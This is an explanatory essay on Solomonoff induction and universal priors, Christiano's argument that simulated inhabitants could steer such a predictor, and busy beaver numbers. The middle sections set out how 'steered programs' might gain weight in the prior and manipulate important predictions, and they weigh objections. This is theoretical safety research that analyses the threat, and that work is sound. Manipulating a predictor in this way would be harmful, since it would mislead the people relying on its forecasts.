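# Could the Simplest Explanation Be a Simulated Mind? Busy Beavers, Solomonoff Induction and Trust in Simplicity Priors

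## What is Solomonoff induction, and what does it count as simple?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. It rules out programs whose output conflicts with the symbols seen so far, then predicts the next symbol from the remaining programs, giving short programs far more weight than long ones. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff sketched the idea in a 1960 technical report and developed it in a two-part paper in 1964. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but computer scientists and philosophers still study it as a possible ideal of prediction.

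Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, as Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011). He faced an old problem in statistics. Bayes's rule gives a way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in, but it does not supply the starting probability, called the prior. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) took the prior from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print the data. He dealt only with the continuation of one long string of symbols, but he wrote in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that almost all problems of induction, if not all, fit that form.

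The set of all programs includes simulations of whole worlds, some with inhabitants. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that these inhabitants could skew the predictions. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how the method measures a program's simplicity.

### Programs and the machine that runs them

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits. What the string does depends on the machine that reads it, so the theory fixes one machine, called the reference machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual design. The machine reads its program from an input tape and writes its results on an output tape, moving in only one direction along each. It also has a work tape for intermediate steps, on which it can move both ways. Computer scientists call such a machine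 monotone because it can add bits to its output but never remove them.

The reference machine must also be universal, which means that it can imitate every other machine of the same kind. It first reads a description of the other machine and then treats the rest of the tape as that machine's input, so it has to recognise where the description ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* spells out one solution. The code starts with a row of ones, closed by a zero, that shows how many bits the length of the description takes up. The length comes next, followed by the description itself. Codes of this sort are called prefix-free because no complete code is the beginning of another.

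This looks like bookkeeping, but the probabilities depend on it. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If each of them counted as a program with weight 2^(−n), the strings of any one length would add up to 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. In a prefix-free set the total can never exceed 1, a fact that goes by the name of Kraft's inequality. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate it with a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. Let 0 stand for the carrot, 10 for the apple and 11 for the orange. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to exactly 1. (A different code would give different weights, and the same holds for the choice of reference machine.)

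### The weight of a string

Suppose that someone fills the input tape by tossing a fair coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the tape begins with one particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. Now take some string of data x. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the chance that the reference machine, with a coin-tossed tape of this kind, produces output that begins with x. As a sum, it reads:

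M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every minimal program p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means that the machine has read all of p, and nothing after it, when it writes the last bit of x. Without that condition, the same program would be counted over and over, each time with different unused bits on the end.

Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that two sorts of program contribute to the sum. With a deterministic program, the machine reads the code and then computes the output without further input. With a sampler, the machine keeps reading the tape after the code and uses the later bits as random numbers. The crudest sampler copies the tape to the output. It can produce any string, so every string has some weight, but it needs one bit of tape for each bit of data.

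A string of one hundred ones shows the difference. Coin tosses produce it with a probability of about 10^(−30), the same as any other string of that length, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) note in *Algorithmic probability*. Yet nobody who saw a hundred ones in a row would attribute them to coin tosses. M gives the string much more weight because a short program can print it. If a loop that prints ones takes 20 bits on the reference machine, that loop alone gives the string a weight of about one in a million, and the copying program adds almost nothing.

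M gets the name "universal" from a theorem by Leonid Levin, who also put Solomonoff's informal ideas on a rigorous footing. Take any computable rule that assigns probabilities to strings. M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rule gives it, and the fraction is the same however long the string grows. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, draws the consequence: one distribution can replace any computable prior with almost the same resulting predictions. (How many errors "almost" allows is a separate matter, and there is a theorem about that too.)

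### Predicting the next bit

To predict, divide one weight by another:

M(next bit | past) = M(past and next bit) / M(past)

The denominator is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the past. The numerator is the weight of those that reproduce the past and then print the bit in question.

Imagine that just three programs fit the data so far, that all three are deterministic, and that they do not all continue in the same way. (In truth infinitely many programs fit any data, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.)

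| Length | Weight | Share of the total | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 = 32/32,768 | 32/41, about 78% | 1 |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 = 8/32,768 | 8/41, about 20% | 0 |
| 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1/41, about 2% | 0 |

The prediction is a 78% chance of 1 and a 22% chance of 0. If the next bit is 0, the 10-bit program is eliminated. The other two keep their ratio of eight to one, so their shares become 8/9 and 1/9, or about 89% and 11%. Length alone determines a deterministic program's starting weight, and after that the data either eliminate the program or leave its weight unchanged.

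A sampler, by contrast, loses half its weight for each random bit that has to come out right, because each such bit makes the program one bit longer. This is how the method handles data that are partly noise. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. M's predictions approach certainty for the even-numbered digits and a probability of one half for the odd-numbered ones.

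A program may print the data so far and then print nothing more, perhaps because it has stopped or is stuck in a silent loop. If the 12-bit program in the table did this, the prediction would be 78% for 1 and 2% for 0, and the remaining 20% would go to neither bit. This bothered Solomonoff, who preferred to rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1 (here that would give 97% and 3%). He argued the point at length with Levin and with the logician Robert Solovay. In 2008 Solomonoff showed that the expected sum of the missing probabilities, over the whole sequence, is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity of the process that generates the data.

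### Programs that halt and programs that go on

Most popular accounts of Solomonoff induction begin with the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. M instead covers programs whose output begins with x, whether or not they continue afterwards. Prediction uses the programs that continue, because a program that has halted gives no next bit.

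The two can differ, for example when x is a run of exactly 739,284 ones. A program that prints ones forever produces x along the way and can be very short. A program that prints x and halts has to contain the count, and 739,284 takes 20 bits to write down, so K(x) will be about 20 bits larger unless the number has a shorter description. M also gives a high probability to the next symbol being a one, because a program that prints 739,284 ones and then switches to zeros has to contain the count too. Those 20 extra bits give it roughly a millionth of the weight of the program that prints ones forever.

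The prior also has a version for halting programs, usually written m(x), which sums 2^(−length) over the programs that output x and stop. Km(x) is a version of K for programs that need not halt, defined as the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

### Why not just use the shortest program?

Under a radical reading of Occam's razor, a reasoner would find the shortest program that fits the data and predict whatever it prints next. In the example, the reasoner would predict 1 with complete confidence, and would be completely wrong if a 0 followed. The weighted mixture also favours 1, but gives 0 a 22% probability.

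Hutter and colleagues trace the mixture to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Occam, who preferred the simplest. M includes them all and weights them by simplicity. Gács and Vitányi give a more technical reason for using every program. If a string's probability came from its shortest description alone, every probability would be a power of two, and no reasoner could predict anything with a probability of, say, 78%. Picking one program makes sense when the aim is to name the best explanation rather than forecast the next bit. Sunehag and Hutter observe that this problem is closer to the one statisticians address with the minimum description length principle, which selects a single hypothesis.

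A hypothesis can also gain weight by having many equivalent programs, even if none of them is especially short. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so 1,024 programs of 20 bits together weigh as much as one program of 10 bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests the choice of a coordinate system as an example. A physical theory may come out the same under a huge number of such choices, and each choice gives another program for it.

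When does the shortest program settle the matter by itself? When its rivals are much longer and there are not too many of them. Against one rival that is 10 bits longer, it holds 99.9% of the weight. The general theorems are reassuring but looser than they look. For halting programs, Levin's coding theorem says that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so the shortest program always holds at least some fixed fraction of the total. For M the known relation is weaker. Gács and Vitányi give it as

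Km(x) − 2 log Km(x) ≤ −log M(x) ≤ Km(x)

with logarithms to base 2. If the shortest program that fits has 1,000 bits, then −log M(x) lies between about 980 and 1,000. On the scale of description lengths that is close agreement, and Gács and Vitányi conclude that a rule using the shortest explanation is not too different from one using the "most" explanations. But 20 bits is a factor of a million. The inequality by itself would allow the shortest program to hold only a millionth of the total weight, with the rest spread over longer ones, and in that case it would have almost no influence on the next bit.

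### Length has a price and running time has none

The formula for M weights each program by its length alone, regardless of how many steps it takes or how much memory it uses. Two programs of the same length have the same weight, even if one prints a bit every microsecond and the other computes for 10^100 years between bits.

Here, "simple" means only that a short program can generate the data. The first billion binary digits of π are simple because a short program generates them. The program takes longer to reach the billionth digit than the tenth, but it needs no more code. A list of a thousand coin tosses is almost always complex, even though any computer can print it in an instant, because the program has to contain the list itself. It doesn't matter whether the computation is quick, small or easy to understand. A short program can start an enormous, intricate computation, and the method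 still counts only the program's length in bits.

Some philosophers doubt that the method works because it favors simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cites a theorem that the same family of universal priors results if the input tape comes from almost any computable random source instead of a fair coin. A program's length then no longer fixes its weight as described above. Good predictions in the long run are guaranteed because, by Levin's theorem, M never falls below a fixed fraction of any computable rival, and Sterkenburg does not see what Occam's razor adds to this. That might not have bothered Solomonoff, who wrote in a 1997 abstract that the only argument that matters for such techniques is whether they give good probabilities, and that agreement with intuitions about induction is "a peripheral issue".

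### What a computer can and cannot find out

A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs every possible program a few steps at a time, adding new programs as it goes, so that each one eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Whenever it finds a minimal program whose output begins with x, it adds 2^(−length) to a running total. The total never decreases and converges on M(x).

The procedure gives no sign of how much its estimate will still change. If the 10-bit program in the table is very slow, the search might find only the other two programs in its first year. Both continue with 0, so the estimate gives 0 a probability of 100%. When the 10-bit program finally finishes its copy of the data and continues with 1, the estimate for 0 drops to 22%.

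Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Estimates of M(x) only rise, so a later one is always at least as good as an earlier one. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can rise or fall as the estimates of those quantities rise at different times. Sterkenburg classes predictions as merely limit-computable, which means that their estimates eventually converge but the next one may be worse than the last. Using a prediction in practice requires stopping the approximation at some point, and any computable rule for when to stop loses the guarantee of eventual success on every computable sequence.

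Each hypothesis is an ordinary program that anyone with enough time and memory could run, and the search will eventually find any program that fits the data. But no procedure can produce the complete list of programs that fit, for reasons that go back to Alan Turing's halting problem. In the example, someone could run all three programs and check their output against the data bit by bit. They would still have no general way to rule out a 9-bit program that has printed nothing so far but will eventually print the data in full, and such a program would outweigh the other three combined.

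## Could the shortest program that predicts the data be a simulated world with minds in it?

Suppose that the data are a record of everything a certain person has typed, and that the task is to predict the next keystroke. A great many programs reproduce the record. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares four of them as part of his account of Christiano's argument. Each one simulates something and then prints what the person types:

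1. The person and their immediate surroundings.
2. The whole Earth.
3. The whole universe, from the beginning of time.
4. A different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. The program prints what the person types in their simulation.

Simulating only the person would take the least computation. But M ignores running time and counts only the length of the code, so larger simulations may well have shorter programs. Xu thinks the universe probably takes less code than the Earth, because its beginning is easier to describe than the state of a planet billions of years later. Finding one typist in a whole universe takes a good deal of extra code, but he still thinks it possible that the universe program is the shortest overall.

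One reader objected that this seems to conflict with the conservation of information in quantum mechanics, which implies that the early universe should hold as much information as the late one. The reply was that Xu's point concerns descriptions. The shortest description of the Earth's state may consist of the universe's laws, its starting state, and the Earth's location within it.

### What a world program contains

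Here, a world program is a program that simulates a universe and reads its output from some place in it. Its code must contain three things: the laws that turn each moment of the simulation into the next, the starting state, and a readout rule. The readout rule specifies where and when in the simulated universe to look for the output, and which physical events count as a 0 or a 1.

The alternative is a direct description, which stores the data in compressed form with no world behind them. The world program is shorter when

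laws + starting state + readout rule < direct description

with everything measured in bits on the same reference machine.

Here is the comparison for a million bits of typing. All the numbers are invented.

| Program | Laws | Starting state | Readout rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed text, no simulation | – | – | – | 200,000 |
| Person and surroundings | 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 100 | 5,001,100 |
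| Earth | 1,000 | 900,000,000 | 500 | 900,001,500 |
| Our universe | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Another universe that simulates ours | 100 | 100 | 3,500 | 3,700 |

With these numbers, simulating the person takes more code than storing the text, because a brain and a room contain far more detail than the typing reveals. The universe program takes only 4,200 bits, and it stays that length however long the person goes on typing, while the compressed text keeps growing.

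The program for the other universe is 500 bits shorter still, so it has about 10^150 times the weight. But if its readout rule took 4,500 bits instead of 3,500, the program for our universe would have the greater weight by the same factor. The result therefore depends on the readout rule column, which is the hardest to estimate.

The table also leaves out chance. If physics is partly random, the world program is a sampler, and every random event that affects the typing reduces the program's weight. The total reduction could be equivalent to lengthening the program by a great many bits. This would not obviously favour either universe, because a simulation of ours inside another one would need the same events to come out the same way.

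The three parts also don't have to be separate pieces of code. A shorter program might use the same bits twice, for example by treating the code for the laws as the coordinates of the place to read from. The shortest program might not simulate a world at all. *Law without law* (2017), by the physicist Markus Müller, gives some theoretical support for the idea that it would look to observers as if it did. Without assuming a world, the paper postulates that universal induction fixes the chances of what any observer sees next, and derives from this that observers will seem to live in an external world with simple laws. But things would look the same to them if the shortest program simulated a different universe with theirs inside it.

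### How a detour can save code

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain the seemingly odd idea that adding a whole universe could make a program shorter. It works like the ordinary language Python, except that a letter or digit counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row. Otherwise, the system deletes it before running the program. Text inside quotation marks is exempt.

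In ordinary Python, the line print('Hello, world!') displays a greeting. In python^10, the word "print" takes 50 characters and the whole line takes 67. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the programmer can write ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. Typing "exec" in python^10 takes 40 characters, its brackets and quotation marks take four more, and the ordinary line inside them takes 22, for a total of 66.

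That saves only one character, but the 44 characters for exec are needed only once, while each letter of the program itself now takes one character instead of ten. So the shortest version of almost any python^10 program is a Python program wrapped in exec. If the language had no exec, Xu adds, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for some better language first. If python^10 had safety protections that Python lacks, they would hardly matter, because nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

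In the analogy, the other universe corresponds to exec and ours to the code inside the quotation marks. The example proves that such a detour can shorten a program, but it cannot show that simulating a universe would. Xu designed python^10 to be so wasteful that almost any detour would help.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and a second universe, which runs a massive number of simulations, Adversaria. The combined hypothesis, which reaches the data through Adversaria, must specify Adversaria's laws and some sort of pointer to the simulation that has Predictoria's laws. Its description is shortened because it does not have to state Predictoria's laws as well.

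With the invented numbers, our universe takes 1,200 bits for its laws and starting state and the other takes 200, so the detour saves code as long as the pointer takes fewer than 1,000 bits. Picking one item from N equally accessible ones takes about log N bits (to base 2). If the inhabitants run a billion simulations, the pointer takes about 30 bits and the detour saves about 970. If they run every universe that anyone could describe in 1,200 bits, the pointer takes about 1,200 bits and the detour makes the program about 200 bits longer. The saving therefore depends on the inhabitants being selective. They have to single out our universe or make it easier to find than the rest, and whether they would have any reason to do so depends on their motives.

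### How small could an inhabited world be?

Xu tries to estimate the size of the smallest world program with intelligent inhabitants. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Whether a cell is alive at the next tick depends on how many of its neighbours are alive now. These rules can produce intricate behaviour.

For the laws, Xu looks at versions of Life by people who compete to write the shortest possible programs. These take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the smallest, and mentions a friend's opinion that it really contains about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a readout rule of the form "read this cell every so many ticks". His total is "maybe 16 bytes", and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

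The figure for the laws is the firmest, because the programs exist. It is still a minimum over several languages, and M uses one reference machine. (Xu's excuse is that inhabitants can concentrate on predictors whose machine happens to make their world short.)

Xu guesses that eight bytes are enough for the starting pattern. They can describe a block of 8 by 8 cells, which allows about 18 quintillion patterns, and Xu thinks that one of these would eventually give rise to intelligent life. His evidence is that a pattern of 10 living cells can grow without limit, and that a pattern of 12 can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. But growing and copying are a long way from intelligence, and HighLife has different rules from the game Xu uses.

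A short program might avoid this problem by filling an endless board with digits that look random. If some finite pattern leads to intelligent life, a copy of it should turn up somewhere. Describing the starting state would then take only a few bytes, but the readout rule would have to find the inhabitants, who could be anywhere on the board.

The two-byte estimate for the readout rule is the most doubtful of the three figures. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 rules. Xu assumes that the inhabitants can control a cell that takes almost no code to specify, which is much of what he needs to show. The simplest rule would read a cell from the first tick, long before anyone existed to influence it, and would fill the output with junk. Xu points out that a late start need not take much code, because short programs can define enormous numbers, such as the busy beaver numbers, the longest running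 times of halting machines of a given size. A program can run a small machine until it halts and only then start reading the cell. This solves the timing problem, but the inhabitants must still be able to reach the cell and set it at will.

Xu compares his 10 to 1,000 bytes with the amount of data a predictor would have before making an important decision. That data would have to include evidence that someone was using the Solomonoff prior, on a particular reference machine, for a decision that mattered. He guesses that the data would take up at least a million bytes, but admits that the estimate has "some cart-horse issues".

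A reader objected that the inhabited world should be compared with the true explanation rather than with the raw data. The true explanation consists of our universe plus the data's location in it, and the reader argued that in an orderly universe this should be much shorter than the data. Xu replied that he meant a million bytes of Kolmogorov complexity, so the data would take up a million bytes even after the best possible compression.

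The reply answers the objection but changes what the estimate can prove. If the shortest program for the data takes a million bytes, neither a 16-byte Game of Life program nor a 1,000-byte one can print the data. Any world program that fits would also need about a million bytes, and nearly all of them would do something other than create inhabitants. Xu accepts this and suggests that the remaining bytes could specify a world whose inhabitants are more likely to care about the decision in question. By his figures, then, inhabitants add very little to the length of a program that size. This doesn't show that the program with inhabitants is the shorter one, which would also require an estimate for the rival program.

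### Containing minds, depending on minds, obeying minds

Discussions of world programs often conflate three possibilities. A program may contain minds that have no effect on its output, its output may depend on what the minds do, or the minds may deliberately choose the output to influence whoever is using it to make predictions. The last kind is called a steered program.

One of Xu's examples can illustrate all three. A program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. If nobody goes near the Moon again, the program contains billions of minds but its output depends only on geology. If a mining company moves iron in and out as prices change, the output depends on human decisions, but nobody is thinking about the output. If a group of people works out that such a program would have some weight in M, and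 moves the iron in and out to spell a message in the output, the program is a steered program.

The code is the same in all three cases. Steering does not require an extra instruction, because the people in the simulation do the steering. We therefore cannot distinguish an innocent world program from a steered one by length alone.

Some of these claims are much more plausible than others. If our universe runs on simple, computable laws, the shortest program that predicts a person's typing may well be our own universe plus a rule for reading out the typing. That program contains minds, and its output depends on one of them, because the person decides what to type. This is harmless, and it is what a good explanation of typing should look like. Christiano's malign prior argument requires steered programs to have enough weight to influence important predictions, and neither of the milder claims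 implies that they do.

### The program that runs everything

Some very short programs contain every possible mind. One runs all programs a few steps at a time, as the search that approximates M does. This program came up in 1999 on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. One member argued that it must be the most likely universe for us to live in, because it is so short and would "create every mind in every possible situation".

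The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, replied that the relevant program is the shortest one that computes our universe and nothing else. He compared the run-everything program to one that computes π. He wrote that every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in the binary expansion of π, which mathematicians believe but have not proved, so a program for π also produces the beginning of every universe. But picking out one particular string requires specifying its position, which takes extra bits. If the digits behave like coin tosses, a given string of 1,000 bits first turns up around position 2^1000, which takes about 1,000 bits to write down.

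The run-everything program has the same problem. Its output mixes the outputs of all programs, so it does not begin with the data. To make it print the data, a programmer would have to add an instruction such as "print only the output of program number so-and-so". There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so the number of a 1,000-bit program takes about 1,000 bits to write. The result contains every possible mind, but it is longer than the selected program alone by the length of the run-everything code, so it is useless as a shortcut.

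The program can sometimes identify a string by description instead of by a numerical address. It could search all the worlds it runs for a string with some special property, such as appearing more often than any other. If the property is easy to state, the search might take far less code than an address would.

### The program that learns

A hypothesis can be a general predictor instead of a simulation of the data's source. Such a program reads the bits printed so far, calculates how probable each value of the next bit is, and picks the bit at random with those probabilities. Because it is a sampler, its effective length is the length of its code plus some extra length for every bit it did not predict with certainty.

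Suppose a predictor has 2,000 bits of code (another invented number) and always gives the correct next bit a probability of 90%. Each bit of data then adds about 0.15 bits to the total. A million bits of data add about 152,000 bits, which brings the total to about 154,000 with the code included. That is smaller than the total for the compressed text in the table, but far larger than the total for either universe.

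A more sophisticated predictor could imitate Solomonoff induction by applying the method to every program up to some huge length, running each for some huge number of steps. This is computable because the limits are fixed in advance, and the code could be quite short. If the 4,200-bit universe program is among the candidates and runs fast enough to stay within the limits, the predictor's total penalty for errors is at most about 4,200 bits. But the predictor's own length of 2,000 bits must be added to that. M already includes the candidates directly, with roughly 2^2000 times the weight they have inside the predictor. So the predictor adds almost nothing to M, although it does contain simulated worlds and whatever minds live in them.

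The minds in a world program could also do the predicting themselves. Xu expects the programs that do best at a prediction task to contain, more often than one would think, agents that want to do well at it. He argues for this mostly by analogy with important decisions, where the agents have something to gain. Programs containing such agents are scored like any other predictor. The code for their world, the code for the readout rule and each uncertain guess all add to the total description length.

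### Is the readout rule too expensive?

The main objection to steered programs is that the inhabitants cannot know how to influence the output. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, an online reply to Christiano's essay, bases this objection on the design of the reference machine. The simulated world exists on the machine's work tapes. The machine writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so nothing on that tape can affect the simulated world. The inhabitants could discover every law of their physics and still not know which events, if any, produce output.

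In the comments, Christiano's critic gives a small example. A machine has ten internal states and reads one of two symbols on each of two work tapes and an input tape, which makes 80 possible situations. In each, the machine can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 10^38. All of them are compatible with the same visible world. Specifying one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants guess which one applies to them.

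Christiano answers that none of those 3^80 rules would read a camera on Earth either. In a universe built on the Game of Life, a recording on Earth would be a pattern of magnetism on part of a hard drive, moving through space at high speed, so a rule that followed it would need a lot of extra code. The innocent program, which simulates our universe and reads the real data, has to include that code. Whatever makes readout rules long lengthens both this program and its competitor, so only the difference in length counts.

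He thinks the difference strongly favours the inhabitants. The people who made the camera knew nothing about the machine and were not trying to make the camera easy for it to find. A civilisation that was trying could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, produce collisions at energies that never occur naturally, or do many such things at once. At least one of these should be easier to specify than a particular camera. The camera does appear earlier in history, when less is going on in the universe, but he considers this advantage minor.

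This seems right but incomplete. A long readout rule is no argument against world programs in general, because our own universe needs one too. But the inhabitants' signal also has to match this particular camera's data, out of all the data that anyone anywhere might want to predict. The *Response* argues that the information needed to single out the camera must therefore be counted against them after all. Christiano replies that they would imitate only data behind important predictions, so the amount to count is just the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, which he calls rather small.

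The critic then proposed a different rival, a program that searches all possible worlds for data on which important decisions depend and prints that data, with no inhabitants choosing anything. He estimated that its special code would take 30 bits. For the steered program he allowed 18 bits for inhabitants to arise, 18 for the output to start only once they are ready, 40 for them to guess a channel they can control, and 20 for them to decide to imitate the data and later mislead. The total is 96 bits, 66 more than the search program needs, so the search program gets about 10^20 times the weight of the steered one.

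These were quick guesses with wide ranges, 18 to 150 bits for the channel alone and 18 to 100 for the search program. Christiano suggested that a steered program could use a search too, looking through possible worlds for signals that their inhabitants had made to be found. He thought it extremely likely that this would take less code than searching for important data. The critic agreed that such a search would save a significant amount of code, and partly because of the suggestion he lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25. But his first impression was that the two searches would come within 8 to 15 bits of each other, a factor of between 256 and about 33,000 in weight.

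Neither of them could check, because no procedure finds the shortest program of either kind. Even the critic's own candidate, which has no steering, has to simulate enormous numbers of inhabited worlds to determine which data matter to the people in them.

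## Why can no one compute busy beaver numbers or find the shortest program?

Someone searching for the shortest program that prints some data cannot always tell whether a running program will never finish or is merely slow. If they knew the longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting, they could wait that long and then rule out any program of that length still running. Busy beaver numbers are time limits of this kind. Each one is a definite number, and mathematicians have worked out the first five, but no program can compute them all.

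### A competition for small machines

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced busy beaver numbers in 1962. He defined them using Turing machines, idealised computers with an endless tape of squares that each hold a 0 or a 1. A machine has a fixed number of states. At each step it reads one square, and a table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The table can also make it halt.

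The busy beaver number BB(n) is the most steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes on a tape of zeros. Here is the two-state example that Aaronson gives in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a survey from 2020:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

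Starting in state A, it runs as follows:

| Step | State | Reads | Action | Ones on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | keeps the 1, moves left | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halts | 4 |

There are 6,561 two-state machines. Some run forever and none of the others takes more than 6 steps, so BB(2) = 6.

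The known values are BB(1) = 1, BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870. Experts did not expect to get this far. In 1963 Radó wrote that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present" (quoted in Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Allen Brady published a proof for four states twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

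### How an online group settled BB(5)

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which proved that BB(5) was at least that large. To prove that it was no larger, someone had to show that all the others among the 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines either halt within that many steps or never halt.

Tristan Stérin started a website for the problem, bbchallenge.org, in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post, and some never gave their names. They filled in a machine's table only as far as its run required, so machines that differed only in unused entries counted as one. This left 181,385,789 machines to analyse. The group had programs that could decide whether a machine halts for nearly all of these. The usual method was to show that a machine runs forever by finding a set of tape configurations that includes the starting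 one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it.

No such program could settle thirteen of the machines, so the group had to prove individually that each never halts. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), which checks every step of a formal proof. Such checking matters more than usual here because there are so many cases. Brady's proof for four states relied partly on his own reading of long printouts, whereas anyone can rerun the Rocq proof.

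Nobody designed the winning machine to do arithmetic, but its run amounts to applying this rule to a number x on the tape, starting with 0:

- If x is divisible by 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3.
- If x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, replace it with (5x + 22)/3.
- If x leaves remainder 2, halt.

The number goes from 0 to 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and finally 12,284, which leaves remainder 2. Each round takes about 5x²/9 steps, so most of the 47 million steps come from the last few rounds. If the remainders were random, only about one run in 200 would last this long, so the machine holds the record partly through luck.

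The rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Mathematicians believe that repeating this always leads to 1, but no one has proved it. With five states, every rule of this general kind turned out to be tractable.

### The jump to six states

The lower bounds on BB(6) are too large for ordinary notation, so mathematicians write them with arrows. One arrow is exponentiation, so 2↑3 is 2^3, or 8. Two arrows stand for a tower of exponents, so 2↑↑3 is 2^(2^2), or 16, and 2↑↑4 is 2^16, or 65,536. The next, 2↑↑5, has 19,729 digits.

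In June 2025 mxdys proved that

BB(6) > 2↑↑2↑↑2↑↑9

Reading from the right, a tower of nine 2s gives one number, a tower of that many 2s gives a second, and a tower of *that* many 2s gives the bound. In 2010, the best bound was still a number with 36,535 digits. The same 2025 machine still held the record in early November 2026, according to *BB(6)*, a page on the bbchallenge group's BusyBeaverWiki. The page now gives the machine's running time as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, in a version of the notation that allows fractions.

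Shawn Ligocki, another busy beaver researcher, explained why one more state makes such a difference in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. The record machines all have the same structure. They compute a fast-growing function, divide the result by a small number, halt if they get a particular remainder, and otherwise repeat. In the five-state machine, the function is roughly multiplication by 5/3. In the six-state record from 2022 it is exponentiation, and in the latest one it is the double arrow. Each of these operations is a loop around the previous one, and a sixth state evidently leaves room for more loops.

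Specifying one five-state table among all the possible ones takes 44 bits, and specifying a six-state table takes 56. Those 12 extra bits raise the longest known run from 47 million steps to a tower of towers of exponents. If the readout rule for a simulated world has to start late, a six-state machine could serve as its clock. This would add 7 bytes to the program, plus the code to run the machine.

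### Machines with known rules and unknown fates

Researchers can describe some machines completely without knowing whether those machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines a Cryptid as a machine that follows a fairly simple mathematical rule, where predicting the rule's outcome belongs to a class of unsolved and presumably hard problems. Ligocki proposed the name in 2023. The definition is partly subjective, since people may disagree about which rules are simple and which problems are hard.

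The best-known six-state example is Antihydra, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* credits to mxdys, who reported its odd behaviour in June 2024, and a contributor named Racheline, who found its rules. At certain points in its run, the tape holds two blocks of ones, with a zero between them. Call their lengths a and b. After 11 steps a is 0 and b is 4, and from there:

- If b is even, a grows by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
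- If b is odd and a is at least 1, a shrinks by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The pairs (a, b) begin (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56). Each even b adds 2 to a, the size of the first block, and each odd b subtracts 1. The machine halts if b is odd when a is 0, which happens only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd values of b as even ones.

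If the values of b were even or odd at random, the balance would rise by half a unit per round on average. From a balance of 100, the chance of ever halting would be about 1 in 10^21. Busy beaver researchers call such a machine "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". But b follows a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that the rule produces odd and even values in anywhere near equal numbers. As Brubaker writes in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, no known mathematical technique seems able to settle the question.

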